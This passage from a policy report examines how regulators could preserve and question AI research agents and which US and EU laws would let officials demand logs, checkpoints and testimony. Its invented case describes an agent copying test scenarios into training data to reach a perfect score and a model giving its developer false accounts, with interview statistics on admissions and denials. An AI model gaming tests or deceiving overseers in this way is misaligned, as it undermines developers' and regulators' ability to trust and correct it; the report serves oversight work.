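The preservation order should take effect before the developer knows which agents the regulator wants to question. From then on, the developer must not retrain those models, add instructions or show them the regulator's questions. It must save the full context at the relevant moments, along with the other files needed for a rerun, and list any filters between the model and the questioner. At OpenAI, filters meant to block hacking requests interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis until the company switched them off for the team.

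Investigators then start a separate copy of the agent for each interview, so that no copy sees another's answers, and remove its access to working tools. They begin with an open question, then ask more specific ones. They vary the wording and order, and phrase some questions as ordinary requests, such as a request for a handover note listing every data folder the agent used. This makes the agent less likely to recognise a test and behave unusually well. The table shows the main kinds of question.

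| Kind of question | Example from the invented case | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the logs | Which folders did you copy on the first day? | Whether the agent can report its actions accurately |
| Misconduct the logs rule out | Did you edit the scoring program? | How readily the agent confesses to things it did not do |
| Misconduct the logs confirm | Did any test scenarios enter the training data? | How readily the agent admits what it did |
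| A reason or belief | Why did you copy that folder? | Leads to check against other evidence |
| The same question with the opposite slant | Why was copying it appropriate? Why was it inappropriate? | Whether the agent simply follows the questioner |

Investigators should record every question and answer, including abandoned interviews. Otherwise they could keep asking until one copy confessed and report only that copy.

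Running the interviews would be cheap. If each of 120 copies had to read a million tokens of context, the total would be 120 million tokens, or about $120 at the $1 per million tokens assumed for reading logs. The experts who design the questions and check the answers would cost far more.

### Test results rather than testimony

An agent cannot legally take an oath, and nobody can fine or imprison it for lying. Deleting or retraining it would not be a legal punishment, and a threat to do so might only make it say what the questioner seemed to want. The law should therefore treat its answers as the results of a software test. Investigators would have to show that the test was sound, and the developer's experts should be able to repeat it on the same preserved copy of the agent.

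The enforceable duty would be the developer's: to hand over the agent unaltered and certify that it had done so. Retraining the agent after receiving the order, or secretly instructing it how to answer, would be an offence, as destroying documents is. The developer would not be guilty of an offence just because its agent gave a false answer.

American courts have no special rule for this kind of evidence. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A proposed Rule 707 would extend those requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025.

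The proposed rule has since stalled. The committee responsible for it met on 7 May 2026 and did not recommend action, according to its chair's report, Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. It redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". Except in unusual cases, the redraft would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take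 effect for more than three years.

The American Bar Association calls it redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis. But others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The delay should not matter much to an AI regulator, because it would normally call the expert who conducted the interviews, and Rule 702 already applies to that expert's opinion. A harder problem is that Rule 707, even if adopted, might not cover the most useful answers. It would apply to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a comparison of two works of art. An agent's statement that it copied a folder is more like an ordinary witness's account of events.

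The rule against hearsay probably would not fill the gap. It generally keeps out statements made outside court because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. According to Furman's report, the rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Both sides could question a preserved agent again, but without an oath or a penalty this would only be another test. A regulator would be safest using the agent's answers to find documents and other records, then proving its case with those.

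### Whether a regulator should have this power

The best argument for letting a regulator question research agents is that developers already can. A developer can question its own agents, choose the most reassuring answers and cite them in a safety report. The regulator cannot check that evidence unless it can question the same agents under controlled conditions. Interviews also require few resources, and they can lead investigators to a file or message they would not have thought to look for.

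Critics could reply that reruns provide better evidence than interviews, because a rerun shows what an agent does and an interview produces only a description of it. No experiment has yet shown that a model trying to deceive will describe its conduct honestly. A fluent denial could also reassure officials who do not understand how little it proves. And if admissions led to penalties, developers would have a reason to train their agents to admit less before any preservation order arrived.

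These objections justify limiting the power, but not rejecting it. The regulator would already need access to the checkpoint for reruns, and asking questions adds little risk or expense. The law should forbid the regulator from clearing a developer on the basis of its agents' denials, or penalising one on the basis of an agent's admission alone. Developers should also have to disclose any training that affects how a model answers questions about its own conduct. If later research shows that agents' answers are more reliable than they now seem, the legislature could relax the first two limits.

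### The interviews in the invented case

The regulator resumes 120 copies of the agent from the moment just after it copied the folder. It writes four versions of the questions and puts each version to 30 copies. The correct folder is named by 117 copies, and 114 give the correct number of files. Only four claim to have edited the scoring program, which the logs show the agent never did. The agent can therefore report simple facts accurately and rarely confesses to something it did not do.

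The agent's explanations are much less stable. When the question is neutral, 19 of 30 copies describe the copying as routine preparation. When the question hints at cheating, 22 of 30 say that the agent wanted a better score. The regulator cannot conclude anything about motive from these answers.

However, 41 copies mention a note in a shared folder that recommended the test scenarios as good practice material. The regulator's AI readers had not reported it, because nobody had asked them to look for such advice. Storage records confirm that the note exists. An agent on a different project wrote it five weeks before the experiment.

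To check whether the note made a difference, the experts use the method Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. They restore the agents' model at the same moments as in the earlier reruns, remove only the note from its history, and let it continue. Without the note, the model adds the test scenarios to the training data in 30 of 300 runs (10%), compared with 32% when the note was present. The note made the copying much more likely but does not fully explain it.

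Storage records show that agents in 200 other runs had opened the note. An expert would need about two days to check each run properly, so the regulator uses interviews to decide where to start. It first measures how often the model admits to copying in the earlier reruns, where the regulator already knows what happened. The model admits it in 58 of the 96 reruns in which it copied the scenarios (60%) and falsely admits it in 10 of the other 204 (5%).

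If 10% of the 200 runs involved copying, about 12 of the 20 guilty agents would admit it, and about nine of the 180 innocent agents would wrongly admit it too. By checking those 21 runs, the regulator could expect to find 12 real cases, compared with about two in a random selection of 21. The other eight guilty agents would be among the 179 that denied copying, so the developer could not rely on any of those agents' safety findings until somebody had checked the records.

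## Legal bases in the United States

If the developer in the invented case had its offices in San Francisco, officials could demand its message records, interview its platform engineer or resume 120 copies of its agent only if a law allowed each step. Congress has passed no law for examining AI research, but several older statutes give federal agencies broad rights to documents and testimony. A few states have also begun to regulate the largest AI developers.

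### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has two main ways to get information from AI developers. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order a company to answer specific questions about its business in a written report. It doesn't need to suspect an offence, and it mostly uses these orders to study whole industries. In September 2025 it sent them to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to learn how they dealt with risks to children from companion chatbots. The second way is a civil investigative demand, which can also require documents and sworn oral testimony but must concern a possible breach of a law the FTC enforces, usually the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

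On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is not publicly clear which orders the FTC has used, or whether they cover agent logs.

The FTC could use the ban on deception in the invented case, because the developer published a false claim about its model. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. But most agent research never reaches a customer. If agents rigged a test of an unreleased model and the company published nothing, nobody outside the company would have been misled. The FTC could call such careless research unfair, but it would then have to show that the research caused, or was likely to cause, substantial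 injury to consumers.

A section 6(b) order could reach internal research without that link to customers. However, the company would give its own account of events, and would risk a penalty of only about $700 a day for filing late unless the FTC went to court. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought the FTC might use its powers to track advanced models but was unlikely to use them for licensing.

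### The Defense Production Act

On paper, section 705 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to the full set of powers. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence, a term that Congress has gradually widened to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. Under section 705, the president can require companies to supply information and keep records, inspect their premises, and take sworn testimony. The Department of Commerce exercises these powers for the president.

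Under the Defense Production Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from developers of powerful AI models about their training, security and safety tests. According to Bullock and colleagues, the department had started requiring reports by late January 2024 but published almost nothing about what companies had to include. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

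Section 705 applies only when the information would help officials administer the Act, for example by studying whether American industry can support national defence. The department has mostly used it to survey particular industries, and when Bullock and colleagues wrote, its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. A survey could ask how many agents each developer runs and what they work on. Inspecting one company's scoring program would be much harder to justify as a study of industrial capacity.

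Opponents of Biden's order argued that the Act is about production and does not authorise restrictions. Bullock and colleagues considered this argument legally dubious, since a duty to report restricts nothing, but no court has decided the question for AI. The penalties are also weak for a large company. The maximum fine is $10,000, though an individual who wilfully refuses to comply can go to prison for up to a year. The power also depends on Congress renewing the Act, which was due to expire in September 2025 when Bullock and colleagues wrote.

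### Export controls

The Department of Commerce also enforces export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can inspect a company's records and subpoena witnesses. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years.

These powers depend on an actual or suspected export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as one, which matters to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. But an agent that alters a scoring program on an American server does not export anything. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, then announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Even under that rule, officials would have learned very little about the research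 a model's agents did, although it would have helped them find out where the model went.

### What the courts require

An agency can demand documents without evidence that anyone has broken the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Court held that a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for every transcript from the six-day experiment in the invented case would easily meet this test. A court might reject a demand for everything a developer's agents produced in a year as too burdensome, because it could cover several billion transcripts.

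Entry is harder to justify, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn car-dismantling yard because the owner worked in a closely regulated industry. Such inspections must be necessary to serve a substantial government interest, and the statute authorising them must limit when, where and how widely officials can search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. By then, the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car dismantling. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so inspectors would need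 a statute with safeguards, and usually a warrant as well.

### State laws on frontier AI

State laws require developers to publish and report a good deal of information but give officials few new ways to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks (developers' written plans for managing severe risks from their models) and incident reporting.

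California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Brookings, developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. Large developers' frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the developers must regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of those risks.

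The office has no right under SB 53 to see the transcripts behind a summary. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general has a separate, general power to subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating breaches of state law. In the invented case, the attorney general could probably use that power to investigate a breach of SB 53 if the model's deception affected the risk of a catastrophe, but not if it only made the model a less reliable office assistant.

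SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, mainly those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The platform engineer who warned colleagues about the access fault might not qualify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

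Two other California measures concern private auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Either could improve the supply of competent auditors, but as introduced, neither would require developers to give state officials access to their internal research.

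New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The Act's final text largely follows California's law, including on internal use. The department has long examined banks, which should help it recruit and train staff, but its power to do so comes from banking law and does not automatically extend to AI developers. If a developer seemed to be breaking the RAISE Act repeatedly, New York's attorney general could use a general power to subpoena businesses suspected of persistent illegality.

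The Illinois law, SB 315, adds a duty that the other two lack. Large developers will need an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, according to *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's summary of the new rules, published in late November 2026. The audit can cover internal deployment to the extent that the developer's commitments do, but it mainly establishes whether the company kept those commitments. In the invented case, an auditor could find full compliance if the company had never promised to keep test scenarios away from its agents. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

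### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest rules apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

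Each of these developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would get timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the department and the developer at the same time. The bill expressly covers risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or after a critical safety incident.

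In the invented case, the Under Secretary could have an IVO repeat the test of the deceptive model. The IVO could read the transcripts, interview the researcher and perhaps run the checkpoint, since the developer must give it access to its systems. The investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate for much less access. But the IVO could demand only what it reasonably needed to assess catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model evading its developer's control. The developer could argue that false accounts in 8% of test scenarios did not come close to such an incident.

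Officials would have much weaker powers than the IVO. They could ask for the IVO's unredacted report and its supporting materials, but the bill does not let them demand other records from the developer, enter its premises or question its staff. If the IVO did not use the transcript of the agent copying the test scenarios to support its report, officials would have no right under the bill to obtain the transcript. The developer could also delete it, because the duty to keep records for five years covers only the report and its supporting materials.

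Officials also lack a penalty to enforce the access they do get. A developer that obstructs its IVO faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of each violation, but the list of provisions that carry this penalty omits the duties to keep records and to show officials the IVO's materials. The list instead includes a provision about state attorneys general that imposes no duty on developers, so the drafters may have cited the wrong provision. The US attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance, but a developer that delayed until then would pay no penalty for the delay.

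The bill gives officials much more power to stop a model than to investigate one. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that developing or using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend the work, including internal use. The first order can last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days each. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by having its agents build a successor. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator can go to prison for ten years. But the Secretary must set out the facts behind the finding, and would depend on the IVO and the developer for most of them.

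Smaller developers would face a lighter version of these duties. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit against their own frameworks. Like the larger companies, they would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and tell the government about catastrophic risks from internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent hiding an ordinary shortcut in an experiment probably would not count.

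As private bodies, IVOs can pay salaries that a government agency cannot, and the department could revoke the licence of any IVO that approved unsafe models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

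The developer would choose its own IVO, however, and an IVO that asks difficult questions might lose the client. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the industry and lets the department set the details of the conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, which would make them more willing to take on the work but give them less reason to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that no independent private market for this work exists yet. It wants the government to do the checking at first and to keep its authority after private firms take over.

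*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But a fault that only invalidated a safety test might not qualify as such an incident, and the bill would not protect an engineer from dismissal for reporting it.

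### Whether federal law would replace state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The ban would cover any state requirement to give auditors access to models, weights, training data or source code, so a state could not fill gaps in the federal scheme by creating its own inspectors. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's attorney general would therefore probably keep the power to subpoena a developer for ordinary fraud, but might no longer be able to use it to investigate violations of SB 53.

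The bill grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal law.

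Supporters of a single national law think complying with many state laws would slow American companies without making anyone safer. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears discouraging development.

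The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating audit powers but would not give federal officials equivalent powers. One national investigator would be better than several agencies demanding the same logs in different formats, but it would be fairer to suspend the state rules only once a federal regulator had the authority and staff to investigate.

### Rival bills and their prospects

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals for regulating frontier AI. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte told Saxena that month that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the House could combine the bill with 11 others for a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January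 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off dangerous models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Like the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, this power would be most useful to officials who already knew what was happening inside a company.

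Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and other agencies could not suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

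Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, and would place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This rule would apply directly to research agents, and a regulator could check compliance only by matching checkpoints to the runs that used them.

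House members put forward two different plans in late November. On the 19th, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a broad bipartisan AI safety law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have put the ban into a bill. Enforcing it would require strong inspection powers, because a company might break it entirely within its own data centres.

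The next Congress may be more willing to act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and that several Republican senators also want AI legislation. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin is unsure, but thinks whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting are more likely to attract majorities that large.

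### Self-policing or compulsion

The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The government could not use the accord to force a company to show its auditor a checkpoint.

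The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. The FTC has long treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same argument against a developer that advertised independent audits and then obstructed them. It would again need to show that the promise mattered to customers.

There is a reasonable case for self-policing. Companies can start at once, while Congress has spent months moving the FRONTIER Act between drafts and committees. Their staff also understand the technology better than most officials, and some of the best outside evidence so far came from access that companies voluntarily gave METR. The catastrophes the bills describe have not happened. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. A hasty law could also require useless paperwork.

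The main argument for compelling companies to provide evidence is that they can otherwise withhold it when it is most damaging. In a competitive market, a company that discloses its failures may lose customers to rivals that reveal less. After the attack on Hugging Face, even Houchin, who had warned against a patchwork of state laws, said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

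The case for letting developers police themselves is strongest for testing methods, since nobody yet knows which tests are best. It is weakest for access to records, since a developer can easily supply a transcript it has already stored. Congress could therefore make access compulsory now and leave most testing methods flexible.

### Each power under American law

The FTC could probably demand the agents' logs in the invented case because the developer had made a false public claim. Without such a claim, officials would have to use a section 6(b) order, the Defense Production Act or a state attorney general's powers. A statute letting one AI regulator demand agent logs from every large developer would be simpler. Under *Morton Salt*, the statute would not need to require suspicion of an offence.

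Federal law strongly protects records once an investigation is expected. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The FTC also tells companies that receive its demands to suspend routine deletion. But routine deletion without intent to obstruct is not a crime under this law, and none of these laws requires developers to record their agents' reasoning. Congress would have to require developers to make and keep agent logs, much as the SEC requires brokers to make and keep records.

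A checkpoint is electronically stored information, so a civil investigative demand might cover it. The FTC has some experience with models, having required several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. But no federal law in force clearly lets investigators retrain a preserved model or have it run under their supervision. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to "systems", which probably includes running a model but may not include retraining it.

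Congress could authorise inspections and let officials get an administrative warrant if a developer refused entry. A judge can issue one without evidence of a crime, as long as the inspection follows a reasonable plan. A statute could also let officials get the warrant in advance without telling the company, so that they could arrive unannounced. Alternatively, Congress could license developers and make inspection a condition of the licence, as it does for nuclear plants. Inspections by private verifiers might still be subject to constitutional limits on searches, because in 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests that railways carried out under federal rules as government searches.

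The FTC can require staff to testify under oath, though witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves. Federal law partly matches the British protection for compelled answers. With the attorney general's approval, an agency can order a witness to answer. Prosecutors then cannot use the answers, or evidence derived from them, against that witness, except in a case about lying or disobeying the order.

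No American statute mentions questioning an AI agent. The closest existing tool may be an order for a written report, which the FTC could use to have a developer put certain questions to its agent and file the answers. The developer could object that it has to report only what it already knows, not run new experiments, and no court seems to have decided the point. The developer would also control the interview. A regulator would need a new law to resume the agent and put its own questions to it, including control questions.

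| Power | Closest law in force | What the FRONTIER Act would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | FTC orders and demands; Defense Production Act, if renewed; state attorneys general's subpoenas | IVO access to records; officials' access to the IVO's report and supporting materials | An AI regulator's own right to demand any agent log |
| Preserving evidence | Criminal law against deliberate destruction | Five-year retention of IVO reports and supporting materials | A duty to create and keep agent logs; preservation orders with set time limits |
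| Securing and running checkpoints | Possibly an FTC demand for the file | IVO access to systems | A duty to keep checkpoints; supervised reruns and retraining |
| Entering premises and systems | Defense Production Act, if renewed, for its own purposes | IVO access only | Inspection by officials, with a warrant procedure |
| Interviewing staff | FTC demands for testimony; Defense Production Act, if renewed; state subpoenas | IVO access to staff | Interviews by an AI regulator; protection for witnesses against dismissal |
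| Questioning agents | No clear power; possibly an FTC order for a written report | Possibly IVO access to systems | An express right to question an unaltered agent under controlled conditions |

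## Legal bases in the European Union, the United Kingdom and international agreements

If the developer in the invented case also sold its models in Europe, the European Commission could demand much of the evidence that American officials would need a new law to obtain. The EU AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. The UK has no comparable law, and no treaty lets international inspectors examine AI research.

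### The AI Act's powers over models

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Some models also count as having "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate and enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

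The Commission will normally start by requesting information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the law as amended in July 2026, lets it demand the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

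If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then request access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

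Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a provider's commitments legally binding, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* For example, a developer might promise to keep its agents' transcripts for three years to end an inquiry, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke that promise.

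Article 101 limits fines to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a limit of 1% for those refusals.

In the invented case, the Commission could ask for the transcripts behind the developer's safety report, but it would have to explain why it needed them to assess compliance. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the Commission's guidance lists loss of control over a model as one of four systemic risks. A model that gives its operators false accounts is relevant to that risk. The link would be harder to establish under the FRONTIER Act's narrower test of catastrophic risk.

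### What an evaluation can include

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials may also inspect and modify the "system state" while interacting with the model, and they can have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify the speed and capacity it needs. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill for this.

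Most of the tests in the invented case would fit these rules. Experts who have the weights and control the system state could restart an agent from a chosen moment, edit its chain of thought, read its activations or ask it questions. Retraining is less certain because the regulation doesn't mention it. The Commission could argue that its experts may retrain the model because the provider's employees can. The provider might reply that a retrained model is no longer the model under evaluation.

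The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would track officials' access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This would stop managers and agents from using login records to follow an inspection. But those records could also help detect an intruder using an official's password, or settle a dispute over whether an official had altered the model by mistake. The Commission should therefore keep its own tamper-evident record of each session.

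A provider might challenge the extent of this access. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add to it, and Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Weights and hosting infrastructure probably qualify as appropriate means, because some evaluations would be impossible without them. The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, so the courts have had little time to consider it.

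The regulation also covers the choice of independent experts. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, and it must look back at least 12 months for contracts between the expert and any provider. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission would have to weigh METR's experience, for example, against its ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt.

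In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It might use this power to stop a provider from deleting a checkpoint. However, it would first need to show a risk of serious damage and make an initial finding that the provider had broken the law. Regulators often need a preservation order before they have that much evidence. A provider could also argue that such a strong power should come from the legislature, as it does in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

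### Past logs and old checkpoints

Article 91 is broad enough to cover agent logs if they exist and the Commission can explain why it needs them. In a similar dispute in competition law, the Court of Justice annulled a request to a cement maker in 2016 because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. In another, the General Court in 2023 upheld a demand that Meta hand over documents containing certain search terms. A request for every transcript that mentioned the scoring program or the folder of test scenarios would therefore probably stand if the Commission gave clear reasons.

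The Act doesn't require developers to keep such transcripts. Article 21 entitles authorities to the automatically generated logs of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but research agents would rarely qualify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules on models, fills only part of this gap. Its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to keep descriptions of their model evaluations, with the results, for ten years after releasing the model. In the invented case, the developer would have to keep its account of the perfect score but could delete the transcripts of the other 59 attempts.

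The Commission may need this evidence for much longer than a developer would normally keep it. The Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine. Any request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

Earlier checkpoints may be part of the model under evaluation, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and including later development. This supports access to all 60 altered versions in the invented case, though the Commission could test only the checkpoints the developer had kept. The research agents ran on a different model, so the Commission would have to justify access to that one separately.

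The 2026 regulation also allows the Commission to set the method and duration for sharing information in real time. The Commission could use this power to read agents' transcripts as the agents work, but it would first have to show under Article 91 that it needed a continuous feed.

### Entering premises and questioning staff

Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's premises or compel an employee to answer questions. In July 2026 EU lawmakers created an inspection power for certain AI systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials can enter an operator's business premises in the EU, copy data, seal records, and ask staff for explanations. They can call on national authorities, including the police, if the company obstructs them. Some countries require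 a judge's permission first.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. This power is closer to a preservation order than anything in the rules on models. The office can recover its costs from companies that have broken the rules.

The new powers cover AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*. ChatGPT is one such system, and a research agent seems to be another. But the office can inspect only to enforce duties that apply to the system, and the Act places few duties on systems that are not high-risk. Almost none may apply to a research agent used only inside the company.

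Officials could not safely visit an office to inspect a chatbot while secretly looking for agent logs. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion before an earlier inspection. Officials who found a suspicious transcript by chance could still use it to open a new inquiry.

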